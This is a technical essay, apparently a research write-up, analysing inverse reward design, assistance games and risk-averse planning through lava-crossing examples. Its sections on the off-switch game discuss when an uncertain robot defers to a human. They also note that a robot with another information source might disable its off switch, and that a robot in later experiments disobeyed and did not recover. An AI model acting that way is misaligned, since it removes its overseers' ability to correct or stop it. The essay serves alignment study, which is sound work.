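The equations for language interpretation and reward design are also alike. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* makes the probability that a speaker chooses some words proportional to exp(α × utility), where α measures how rational she is. The listener then applies Bayes' rule to infer what she meant. In reward design, the designer is the speaker, the proxy reward is what she says, and the true reward is what she means, so a robot that simply maximizes the proxy is like a listener who takes her words literally.

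Goodman and Frank report good evidence that people listen in this way. In one experiment, participants divided $100 between possible interpretations of a word, and the model's predictions closely matched their average bets. But speakers may not be as rational as listeners assume. Goodman and Frank cite evidence that speakers are often self-centered and prone to error. Inverse reward design depends on the theory being right about speakers, because Assumption 1 is about how designers choose, so the evidence about listeners supports it only indirectly.

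Goodman and Frank's basic speaker wants her listener to have accurate beliefs, whereas Alice wants her robot to act well. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell (2022), combine the two by modeling a speaker who chooses her words to maximize the reward her listener will earn. In their example, an expert teaches someone to pick mushrooms. She can give an instruction, such as "pick that mushroom", or a description, such as "blue ones are bad". Some experts consider only the patch in front of them, while others also consider patches the learner will visit later. If the learner knows how far ahead the expert is thinking, interpreting her words amounts to inverse reward design.

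*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers and colleagues, 2022) takes the same approach as inverse reward design, treating what people say as proxy rewards in words. The listener usually doesn't know how far ahead the speaker is thinking. In one simulation, speakers thought only about the current situation, but listeners assumed they were thinking further ahead. These listeners generalized too far and did worse than listeners who took every word literally. A listener who inferred both what the speaker meant and how far ahead she was thinking avoided this problem, but drew more cautious conclusions.

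Inverse reward design avoids the problem by assuming that the robot knows which environment Alice had in mind. If the robot wrongly believed that she had tested it on maps where it could choose to cross lava, it would take her weight of 0 as a deliberate judgment and stop being cautious about lava. If she had considered lava and judged it harmless, a robot that didn't know this would be cautious for no reason. Alice can also write weights for things that her training map doesn't contain, just as the mushroom expert can talk about patches that nobody has visited. The 2017 model ignores those weights, but a model with a longer horizon could learn from them.

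### Limits the authors give

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors list several limits of their method. One is that every candidate reward is a weighted sum of features, so the right features have to be available. In their example, a robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. What Alice wants is unlikely to be a weighted sum of those three colors, and if it isn't, inference would not find a good candidate.

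Some of this restriction comes from the 2017 implementation, not from Assumption 1. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the inference uses only the behavior a proxy produces, so the true reward may have a more complicated form than the proxy. In simulations, they asked only about proxies that were weighted sums and still inferred a true reward with hundreds of terms for interactions between features.

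Whatever form the candidates take, the prior has to include the true reward or something close to it. If lava were really worth −100, the robot in the worked example could never learn this, because −10 is the lowest value it considers. If its list had contained only 0 and +7, it would have been uncertain about lava's value without considering that lava might be harmful.

The model of the designer's mistakes is also simple, treating them as random and independent, with serious ones rare. On Alice's first map, the probability of a mistake that loses her 2 points is 0.12. If it lost her 6 points, the probability would be about 0.002. "Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that real designers may make systematic errors and proposes studies with human subjects to find out whether they do.

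Systematic errors could mislead the robot badly. Suppose Alice habitually sets penalties too low, and on ten training maps her proxies send the robot over grass she would prefer it to avoid. The robot treats the ten proxies as independent evidence and multiplies their likelihoods, so with each new map it becomes more confident that she doesn't mind the grass.

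## Why the robot avoids unfamiliar terrain

The inference leaves Alice's robot with three equally probable values for a lava cell: −10, 0 and +7. In the Future of Life Institute's report on NIPS 2017, the robot's cautious policy is a separate step that follows the inference. Without it, a robot with the same beliefs may still drive into the lava.

Suppose the robot faces a new map with two routes to the target. It can cross one lava cell and two dirt cells, or take a detour over six dirt cells. As before, each dirt cell is worth −1, and we can leave out the target's value.

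| If lava is worth | Crossing earns | Detour earns | Crossing minus detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| +7 | +5 | −6 | +11 |
| Average | −3 | −6 | +3 |

### Planning for the average

A robot that plans by expected reward picks the route with the highest average reward over the posterior. Crossing the lava averages −3 and the detour −6, so the robot crosses. A robot that took Alice's reward function literally, with lava at 0, would take the same route, so the inference has changed only the robot's beliefs.

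*Inverse Reward Design* points out that a robot that maximizes average reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function. The average value of a lava cell is −1, the same as dirt, so the robot treats lava like dirt no matter how far apart the three values are.

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that such a robot in effect assumes that anything the designer overlooked has its prior value, which he thought could be a good assumption. For all the robot knows, the strange cells could be a magic carpet that takes it straight to the gold. Daniel Filan, the host, replied that this would be uncertainty about how the world works, not about what people want. He suggested lava that a robot can safely drive through but that makes the robot hot enough to burn people's hands.

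A pessimistic prior could make even this robot avoid lava. On this map, it takes the detour if the average value of lava is below −4. The average would fall below that if we replaced −10 with −100, or if we raised the probability of −10 above 5/9 and split the rest evenly between the other two values. But Alice's training map provides no evidence for either change, so the caution would come entirely from whoever chose the prior.

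Hadfield-Menell said that he and his co-authors had used a normal distribution out of laziness, and that the prior should leave more room for extreme failures. Filan pointed out that extreme values wouldn't help if they were symmetric. For example, if lava is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100, its average value is 0 and the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the bad tail should be heavy, but thought that by then it might be easier to change the robot's objective than to keep adjusting the prior.

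The posterior alone has more effect in the example with two sensors, where the strange cell was worth 10, 3.5 or −3 and the real target 10. Suppose the robot must cross three dirt cells to reach the strange cell and seven to reach the target. Under Alice's function, the strange cell earns a net 7 and the target 3. If the three candidates are equally probable, the strange cell's net reward averages only 0.5, so a robot that plans for the average goes to the real target. Averaging makes an uncertain reward less attractive, but it doesn't stop the robot from crossing terrain that is on average no worse than dirt.

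### Planning for the worst case

The 2017 robot planned for the worst case instead. It drew a sample of reward functions w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and chose the path ξ that did best under the least favorable of them. In other words, it maximized

min over i of w_i · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) lists the features of the path. If all three values of lava appear in the sample, crossing scores −12 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the detour. It would still cross if the detour were 13 dirt cells long.

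The robot is also more cautious when the sample is larger. With only one draw, it would take the detour a third of the time, when it drew −10. With two draws it would do so 56% of the time, and with ten, 98%. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that the lowest value in a sample tends to lie near some low percentile of the distribution, which connects the method to value at risk, a standard measure of risk.

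*Inverse Reward Design* gives another version of the rule, which takes the minimum at each step and then adds up the results:

sum over the states s in ξ of (min over i of w_i · φ(s))

The path-wide and stepwise rules give the same scores on the lava map, but they can differ when a path crosses more than one unfamiliar terrain. Suppose a path consists of one red cell and one blue cell. One candidate reward function values them at −10 and +7, the other at +7 and −10. The path-wide rule scores the path at −3, since that is its total under either candidate. The stepwise rule takes the worst value for each cell separately and scores the path at −20, although neither candidate values both cells at −10. If the alternative is a detour worth −6, the robot crosses under the path-wide rule and goes around under the stepwise rule.

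The stepwise rule is at least as pessimistic about any path as the path-wide rule, and it is easier to compute. It scores each state by its lowest sampled reward, so the robot can then use ordinary planning. The path-wide rule cannot score states one at a time, so it needs a different algorithm.

The stepwise rule also works better with small samples. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar terrains, each independently worth −10, 0 or +7 with equal probability. The path-wide rule finds the true worst case only if a single sampled function sets both terrains to −10, and a sample of ten has no such function 31% of the time. The stepwise rule can take each terrain's −10 from a different function, so it misses the worst case only about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors suggest that this explains why the stepwise rule did better in a trial before their main experiment.

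In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) later used the stepwise minimum and an alternative that subtracts k times the variance of a state's reward from its average. The variance of the three lava values is about 48.7, so a lava cell scores −1 − 48.7k, and the robot takes the detour once k is above about 0.06. Under this rule, the robot can avoid terrain that is certain to be good. If lava were worth 0, 10 or 17, crossing would beat the detour under every candidate, and a worst-case planner would cross. But the variance would still be about 48.7, and with k = 0.5 the robot would take the detour.

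### Why worst cases need a reference point

Adding the same amount to every path's reward leaves the posterior unchanged, so each sampled reward function includes an arbitrary constant. These constants don't affect which path has the highest average, because they shift every path's average equally, but they can change which path has the best worst case. Suppose the sample adds 20 to every path under the candidate with lava at −10 and subtracts 20 from every path under the candidate with lava at +7. Crossing then earns 8, −2 or −15, and the detour earns 14, −6 or −26. The averages are still −3 and −6, but the worst case is now −15 for crossing and −26 for the detour, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. Both worst cases come from the candidate that rewards lava, because it has the lowest constant.

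Hadfield-Menell ran into this problem when he first tried risk-averse planning. He said on AXRP that the attempt "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to work out why. As his algorithm sampled reward functions, the constants drifted at random and usually determined which function was the worst case.

The solution is to pick a reference point, a state or path to which every candidate has to give the same value. If c_i is the reward of the reference point under candidate i, the robot maximizes

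min over i of (w_i · φ(ξ) − c_i)

and the arbitrary constants cancel. The original comparison of −12 with −6 didn't need this correction, because all three candidates valued dirt at −1 and therefore agreed about the detour. The detour was already serving as the reference point, although nobody had chosen it.

Changing the reference point, which scores 0 by definition, can reverse the robot's decision. If the detour is the reference, crossing is worth −6, +4 or +11. Its worst case is −6, so the robot takes the detour. If crossing is the reference, the detour is worth +6, −4 or −11. Its worst case is −11, so the robot drives into the lava. The map, posterior and planning rule are the same in both cases. *Inverse Reward Design* uses a similar example to explain that a robot choosing between two actions will always pick the reference unless every candidate favors the other one.

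### Choosing what the robot falls back on

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tried three reference points:

- **The start state.** Every candidate gives the start state a value of 0, so the robot can score 0 by staying where it is. If the target is worth 10, the worst case is −2 for crossing and +4 for the detour, and the robot takes the detour. If there were no detour, it would stay put.
- **Behavior in training.** Here c_i is the reward that candidate i gives to the path the robot took on the training map. For Alice's robot, this was six dirt cells, so the result is the same as with the detour as the reference point. When in doubt, the robot tries to encounter the same mix of features as in training.
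- **All the available paths.** Here c_i is the logarithm of the sum of exp(w_i · φ(ξ)) over every path, which is usually close to the reward of the best path under candidate i. If the two routes on the test map are the only paths, the worst case is about −6 for crossing and −11 for the detour. The robot drives into the lava, because missing out on +7 would cost it more than running into −10.

After the trial mentioned above, they chose behavior in training for the main experiment. They expected the best choice to depend on the situation.

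Using the robot's training behavior as the reference point ties its caution to what is unfamiliar, not just to what is uncertain. Suppose both routes on the training map had crossed one lava cell. The robot would have driven over lava without learning anything about its value. If the start state were the reference point, the robot would still avoid lava on the test map. With its training behavior as the reference point, it would cross the lava because it had done so in training. Crossing would score +4 under every candidate, while the detour's worst case would be −7.

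Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that if a designer wants the robot to act differently when it is unsure, "you have to say what to do in that case". He saw the reference point as where the designer puts in the predictable part of the robot's behavior. I think this makes the avoidance less surprising than it first seems, because uncertainty about lava sends the robot back to dirt only if the designer has made familiar behavior the default.

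The same problem comes up when people train language models on human preferences. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a pessimistic method for learning from people's choices between responses. In its example, one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). Comparing them gives evidence about the weight of the second feature but not the first, which they share. If the method evaluates each response separately, its uncertainty about either one can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting (1, 0) from both leaves only the difference between them, which the comparisons measure.

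Zhu and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which resembles the 2017 paper's choice of training behavior. They also prove a limit on how much reward the pessimistic method can lose. The limit is tighter when the data contain more information about the difference between the best policy and the reference, so a poor reference weakens the guarantee.

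### The price of caution

If lava is worth +7, the detour gives up 11 points. If lava is worth 0, it gives up 4, and if lava is worth −10, it saves 6. Under the robot's own probabilities, the detour gives up an average of 3 points per trip.

The robot would still take the detour if the possible gain were +7,000 instead of +7. The probability of the bad outcome also hardly matters if the sample is large enough. If there were only a 1% chance that lava was worth −10, a sample of a thousand reward functions would almost certainly include that value, and the robot would go around.

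*Inverse Reward Design* concedes that a risk-averse robot also avoids good things, "like a giant pot of gold". Liampas mentions a similar problem, "blindness to success", in simple cautious planners. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors expected that the robot would eventually need to ask its designer follow-up questions, but their 2017 robot couldn't. It also couldn't learn from experience, because its posterior depended only on the prior, the proxy and the training map, so even crossing the lava would not show it what Alice thought of that.

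On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell defended the robot's risk aversion as a heuristic that lets designers use their knowledge that some mistakes are catastrophic without writing out an exact prior. He thought planning conservatively would probably do better even on average. Whether it would depends on what the robot is likely to meet. In the example, the detour would do better on average if terrain of this kind turned out to be worth −10 in more than 5/9 of cases, with the other two values equally common.

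### The prediction under test

The reviews that NIPS (2017) published with the paper touch on two of the premises behind the avoidance. One reviewer observed that the method had beaten the literal robot when combined with a planner "which avoids risks". Another asked what to do about the prior. An exact statement of the prediction has to include both, along with several other conditions:

*The robot takes a familiar route instead of an unfamiliar one whenever at least one reward function in its sample makes the unfamiliar route worse.*

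This holds for the path-wide rule if all of the following are true:

1. The robot does not know the true reward and treats the proxy as evidence about it.
2. It assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behavior in the training environment, and it knows what that environment was.
3. All the paths available in training had the same amount of the unfamiliar terrain, usually none, so the proxy provides no evidence about the terrain's value.
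4. The robot's features allow it to tell the unfamiliar terrain from the familiar kinds.
5. The prior includes a reward function that makes the unfamiliar route worse than the familiar one, and the robot's sample contains it.
6. The robot plans for the worst case in its sample, whether or not the assistance-game framework justifies this.
7. All the sampled reward functions agree on how much better or worse the familiar route is than the reference point.
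8. A familiar route exists, the robot knows where both routes lead, and it has to choose between them without asking anyone.

If the sampled functions also agree about each step of the familiar route, a robot using the stepwise rule will take that route in all the same cases and some others.

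## Whether avoidance follows from the assistance-game framework

A robot that meets every condition for the avoidance except worst-case planning can still drive into the lava. Whether the avoidance follows from the 2016 framework therefore depends on whether the framework requires worst-case planning. The CIRL paper contains a theorem about how a robot in this position should plan, and applied to the lava example, it implies that the robot should cross.

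### Alice's problem as a game in two stages

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a special kind of CIRL game with two phases. The robot learns from a human in the learning phase, where the two take turns, and then acts alone in the deployment phase.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell has described as a game with two turns, fits this pattern with little change. Alice's choice of a proxy reward is the entire learning phase, and the robot's trip across the new map is the deployment phase.

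Under Assumption 1, Alice makes this choice only to get good behavior on the training map, not to teach the robot. The 2016 paper had criticized inverse reinforcement learning for assuming much the same kind of human. On AXRP, Filan suggested that a designer who knew how the robot would interpret her proxy would probably write a different one. Hadfield-Menell agreed this was possible, but said the problem is worth studying only if people are limited, because the question is what to do when the proxy is wrong.

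If Alice had no such limits, the robot would have no reason to avoid unfamiliar states. CIRL assumes that the human knows her own reward in full, including the value she places on lava. Filan pointed out that if she can also type, one equilibrium of the game is for her to write down the whole reward function and leave everything else to the robot. Alice would write down the true value of lava, and the robot would believe her and always take the better route. Hadfield-Menell called such solutions "incredibly brittle" because the robot can do arbitrarily badly if it and the human interpret the symbols differently. They also fail if Alice forgets about lava and leaves its weight at 0, because a robot that trusts that weight will drive into the lava.

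So the best joint strategy doesn't make the robot avoid unfamiliar states. If the framework produces this avoidance at all, it must be as the robot's best response to a designer who overlooks things.

### The best policy for a robot acting alone

By Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, the robot's best response in the deployment phase is the policy that maximizes reward for the mean θ in its belief. How well the human played in the learning phase affects this policy only through the belief she left the robot with.

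The theorem extends a result that Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published in 2007, and the idea behind the proof is short. Once the robot is the only one acting, it receives no more evidence about its reward, so its belief stays the same whatever it does. It therefore can't plan to do one thing if lava turns out to be good and another if lava turns out to be bad. It has to choose a single policy and accept the average result. If a path has features φ(ξ) and the possible weights are w, the average reward is

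E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. The right-hand side is the reward that the path would earn if the mean weights were certainly the true ones. The spread of the belief has dropped out. (When the reward isn't linear in θ, the robot has to average the reward functions themselves, but the reasoning is the same.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with the paperclips and staples. The robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, where θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and it should behave as though θ were 1/6. It will make 90 staples, worth 75 on average, instead of 50 paperclips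 and 50 staples, worth 50 in total.

A worst-case planner would do the same here, since the 90 staples are worth 60 even at θ = 1/3. But if the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2. The mean of θ is then 1/4, and 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average but only 45 at the top of the range. Making 50 of each is worth 50 for any θ, so the worst-case planner does that and gives up 17.5 on average, which is suboptimal by Theorem 2.

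The same thing happens with the lava. Alice's robot has a mean value of −1 for a lava cell, so the expected reward is −3 for crossing and −6 for the detour, and the optimal policy in the deployment phase is to cross. The framework judges a policy by the expected total of the human's reward. By that measure, the cautious robot of 2017 makes a mistake when it takes the detour, and loses an average of 3 points per trip.

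Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, who wrote the CIRL paper, also wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared in November 2016. It describes as well known the result that an agent can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the expected reward if it can't learn more. *Inverse Reward Design* makes the same point before it introduces worst-case planning. Worst-case planning is therefore an extra premise, and it conflicts with the framework's definition of optimal play.

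An optimal robot doesn't necessarily cross the lava. The average value it assigns to lava comes directly from its prior, which the framework doesn't specify. Without a prior, the framework implies neither crossing nor avoidance.

### Could the prior supply the caution?

An obvious remaining defense of the framework is to choose a prior with a long bad tail. As before, a pessimistic enough prior makes even a risk-neutral robot go around the lava. If lava might be worth −50, 0 or +7, with equal probability, crossing is worth −16.3 on average. With the other two values unchanged, any worst value below −19 would be enough to make the robot go around.

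The framework is equally compatible with a prior that has a long tail of good outcomes. If the possible values were −10, 0 and +50, crossing would average about +11, and the robot would choose the lava even over a dirt route one cell long. Both robots play the same game optimally and have learned the same things from Alice, so only their priors differ.

A good argument for the bad tail would still be valuable. Perhaps the things designers forget are more often harmful than helpful. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a company could fit a prior to data about its users, but that much of the analysis of assistance games lacked a more rigorous way of developing priors. If somebody found one and the resulting prior favored caution, the caution would be due mainly to what they had discovered about people or their surroundings, since an ordinary planner with the same prior would avoid lava without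 an assistance game.

The long-tailed prior also does not reproduce the 2017 prediction that the robot takes the familiar route whenever at least one sampled reward function makes the unfamiliar one worse. Suppose the probability of −50 is only 1%, with the rest split evenly between 0 and +7. Crossing averages about +1, so the robot crosses. It would take the detour only if the probability of −50 were above about 14%. A worst-case planner takes the detour in either case, as long as −50 is in its sample. With the long-tailed prior, the robot is less cautious and its caution depends on how likely the harm is, which may well improve on the 2017 prediction.

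### Could worst-case planning stand in for something else?

Hadfield-Menell defends the planning rule as a heuristic by pointing to catastrophic failures and dead ends that designers know about but the model can't represent when it infers the reward. On AXRP, he compared risk aversion to the ability to turn a system off, which he described as "almost like a specification of a type of solution". Researchers want the behavior for intuitive reasons, and he thought several different theories could justify it.

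This is a reasonable argument for building a cautious robot, but it doesn't show that the caution follows from the framework. If a catastrophe can be put into the model, a robot that maximizes average reward already takes it into account. Suppose there is a one in three chance that lava destroys the robot, which would otherwise make twenty more trips worth 4 points each. This lowers the average reward for crossing by almost 27 points, so the risk-neutral robot takes the detour. But this result requires adding an assumption to the game about what lava does to robots.

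If nobody can put the catastrophe into the model, worst-case planning protects the robot only by luck. The rule uses the lowest reward among the sampled functions, so it can't account for a danger that none of them contains. Alice's robot avoids the lava because −10 happens to be among the sampled rewards. If the samples were only 0 and +7, the worst case for crossing would be −2, and the robot would enter the lava no matter how deadly it was.

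Filan mentioned another possible foundation, infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent has a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. Such an agent might have a principled reason to go around the lava. But in CIRL, both players start from a single probability distribution over θ and maximize the average reward under it. Replacing that with a set of distributions and a worst-case rule would give a different theory, and much of the credit for avoiding the lava would belong to the replacement.

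Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes the two kinds of caution differently. Seeking human supervision is a consequence of the theory, because uncertainty "creates incentives" for a robot to do so. For unfamiliar terrain, an engineer adds the caution by using the posterior "to implement a risk-averse optimization scheme".

### What the robot gains by asking

Theorem 2 applies only when the robot has nothing more to learn. Suppose it can ask Alice about the lava before choosing a route, and she answers correctly.

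| If lava is worth | Always detours | Crosses without asking | Asks, then chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| +7 | −6 | +5 | +5 |
| Average | −6 | −3 | −1 |

Asking raises the average from −3 to −1, before subtracting the penalty for interrupting her. A robot that plans for the average will therefore ask whenever that penalty is less than 2 points, and a third of the time it will go around the lava because of her answer. It needs no worst-case rule or pessimistic prior to do this. Asking helps because the robot can act differently depending on the answer, which the robot in Theorem 2 couldn't do.

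The cautious robot in the 2017 inverse reward design paper would have no reason to ask the human a question even if it could. Taking the detour without asking has a worst case of −6, while asking first has a worst case of −6 minus the penalty for asking, so the detour looks better unless that penalty is zero. In this example, then, planning for the worst case produces the avoidance but also removes the robot's incentive to consult the human, and consulting the human is one of the main behaviors that assistance games are supposed to explain.

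*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out the general case. It addresses the worry that a robot with a fixed goal will resist being turned off because, in Stuart Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In the game, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which scores 0. Or it can tell the human what it wants to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

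Let U be what the action is worth to the human. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting rather than switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting rather than acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

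In the lava example, U is the advantage of crossing instead of taking the detour, and its possible values are −6, +4 and +11. Taking the detour corresponds to switching off. The first term is (4 + 11)/3, or 5, and the second is 6/3, or 2. The incentive to wait is therefore 2 points, the same as the value of asking. A yes or no from Alice is enough, without her saying what lava is worth.

The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* adds that the robot has no incentive to switch itself off. In the lava example, switching itself off corresponds to taking the detour without being told to, which would score 3 points less than crossing. The framework gives an uncertain robot a reason to defer, but that is not a reason to hold back when nobody is there to ask.

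The robot has reason to defer only if the human's answer carries information about what she wants. If Alice answered by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 1.5 points more than the detour, while crossing at once would be worth 3 points more than the detour. *The Off-Switch Game* also models a human who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Suppose Alice would let the robot cross harmful lava 23% of the time, and would wrongly forbid crossing 31% of the time when lava is worth 0 and 10% when it is worth +7. The incentive to wait falls from 2 to about 0.76. If those error rates rise to 35%, 40% and 25%, the incentive drops just below zero, and the robot does better to cross without waiting. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

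The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. If it had only 0 and +7 on its list, crossing would beat the detour either way and asking would gain it nothing. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described later work with Milli on a repeated version of the game, in which a human told a robot which of ten actions to take and the robot could disobey. When the researchers hid enough of the features that mattered to the human, the robot sometimes disobeyed in the first round and generally did not recover. Extra features that didn't matter did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out.

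Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their game is limited to cases where the human's decision is the only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

### Acting before the answer arrives

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies what it calls delayed specification assistance games. The robot knows that the human will communicate the complete true reward function after some time, but it has to act before then and can't learn anything more about the function in the meantime. The solution balances the expected reward against the robot's ability to pursue many different rewards later.

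Suppose Alice will soon tell the robot what lava is worth, and the robot can put off choosing a route until then by walking over one extra dirt cell. Waiting averages −2, which is better than the −3 from crossing now. So the robot stays out of the lava for now, without any worst-case planning. If it had to walk over three extra cells, waiting would average −4 and it would cross at once.

This is the closest the framework comes to avoidance, and it follows from maximizing ordinary expected reward. But the robot is keeping its options open, so it would be just as careful about an irreversible move through familiar states. Its caution also depends on someone eventually resolving its uncertainty, and the designer in the 2017 model provides no further information after writing her proxy.

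In a 2020 paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, Rohin Shah and colleagues drew a similar contrast. A reward-learning robot first learns a reward function and then acts on it, while an assistance robot learns and acts within the same problem, so it can take into account what it may find out later. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, cite the same paper for the result that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human strategy amounts to solving a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. In such a problem, information is valuable if it arrives while the robot can still use it. The robot in inverse reward design is a reward-learning robot in Shah's sense, because it finishes learning before it takes its first step.

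### What recent solutions of assistance games do

For a long time, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, so it was hard to see what else optimal robots might do. One recent paper solves a class of these games exactly, and another trains an assistant for a much larger game.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places a block, and then the robot does.

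Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 1/4. She places her block at the side. If the robot assumes she is simply building, and not trying to tell it anything, it raises the probability only to 0.4, because this move would also have been fine for the second shape. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she had placed hers on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the second shape. Either way it builds the wrong one, and she cannot prevent this as long as the initial probability is below 1/3.

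The solution is for the human to put her block on top whenever she wants the second shape, which doesn't reduce her reward. A robot that expects this will take a block at the side to mean she wants the first shape, whatever it believed beforehand. The paper calls the robot corrigible because the human can always get it to pursue her actual goal. The proof requires that she have a distinct signal for every goal and that signaling never reduce her reward. It also concerns the limit in which both players are perfectly rational.

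The robot in this solution picks the action with the highest expected value under its posterior, and the paper derives no tendency to avoid unfamiliar states. The paper mentions that a robot that saw a very unlikely move, such as a block placed far from the others, would typically lose confidence and not act. But it takes this point from earlier work and leaves such moves out of its analysis.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan of the finished house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly.

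At first, the researchers used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. This was a failure of training rather than caution in the face of uncertainty. Early on, most of the assistant's attempts were wrong and lost points, so it stopped trying before it had learned to guess the plan. Their new method trains a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next moves, then searches for actions with a high expected reward. The resulting assistant was more active and was a better solution to the game. Working with a simulated human, it built about 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

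Real people also needed fewer actions with this assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues report no avoidance of unfamiliar states, but their experiments weren't designed to look for it. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they used the same kinds of blocks and the same scoring rule. The assistant with the walls acted on its best guess and waited to see whether the human objected. That works well when a mistake loses one point and somebody is there to undo it, but a robot that learned about lava this way would drive into it before anyone objected.

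## What was already known before 2017

The lava robot used worst-case planning, the premise that the assistance-game framework doesn't supply. Worst-case planning was already more than forty years old by then. By 2003, researchers were also planning for the worst of several possible reward functions. In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published a rule that would keep Alice's robot out of the lava for almost the same reason as the 2017 rule.

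### When the robot doesn't know what its actions do

An ordinary Markov decision process treats the transition rule as known. In practice, the rule is estimated from data, and the best policy under the estimate can do badly if the estimate is slightly wrong. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition rules, and the robot picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, traces such work to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

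The value of a state s is then

v(s) = max over a of min over p of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′) v(s′)]

where a is an action, r is the reward, and p is one of the allowed lists of probabilities for the next state s′. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that solving this can take hardly more computation than ordinary planning. One way they choose the allowed lists is to keep every p that makes the past observations reasonably likely. With fewer observations, the set has to be wider to give the same confidence.

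If nobody has seen what happens on lava, the set has to include every outcome. Suppose the robot must cross one dirt cell to reach the lava, the target is worth 10, and the robot is certain that lava is worth 0, as in Alice's function. In the worst case, the robot gets stuck in the lava and earns −1. The detour earns 4, so the robot takes it, avoiding unfamiliar terrain even though it has no doubt about what Alice wants. Iyengar's method likewise treats the rewards as certain.

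The choice between the path-wide and stepwise rules also has a precedent. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), model nature as an opponent that picks the transition probabilities. Nature either picks once and keeps that choice, as in the path-wide rule, or picks again at every step, as in the stepwise rule. The first version is easier to justify statistically but seems hard to solve, so they solve the second, which is at least as pessimistic. *Inverse Reward Design* also used the stepwise rule fourteen years later, but mainly because it had done better in a trial.

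### When the robot doesn't know the reward

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), plan a route for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen. An opponent has placed sensors that the robot can't detect. Each possible placement gives a different cost function, and the robot plans for the worst case.

McMahan and colleagues point out that the costs could also represent people's preferences. In their example, three judges watch a welding robot, and any of them can eliminate it. One judge cares about speed, another about power consumption and another about precision, so the robot maximizes the lowest of its three scores. If we replace the judges with Alice's three possible values for lava, we get the path-wide rule of 2017, except that McMahan and colleagues also let the robot choose between paths at random. Their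 robot would take the detour too, since −6 is better than −12, but somebody would have to give it the three values.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), come closer still. Their apprentice watches an expert without knowing the weights of the reward function. They treat this as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy ψ, and an opponent then picks the weights w that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. The apprentice maximizes

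min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

where μ(ψ) lists the average total of each feature under the apprentice's policy, and μ_E lists the expert's totals. The apprentice can always score at least 0 by matching the expert, so it never has to do worse than the expert, whatever the true weights are.

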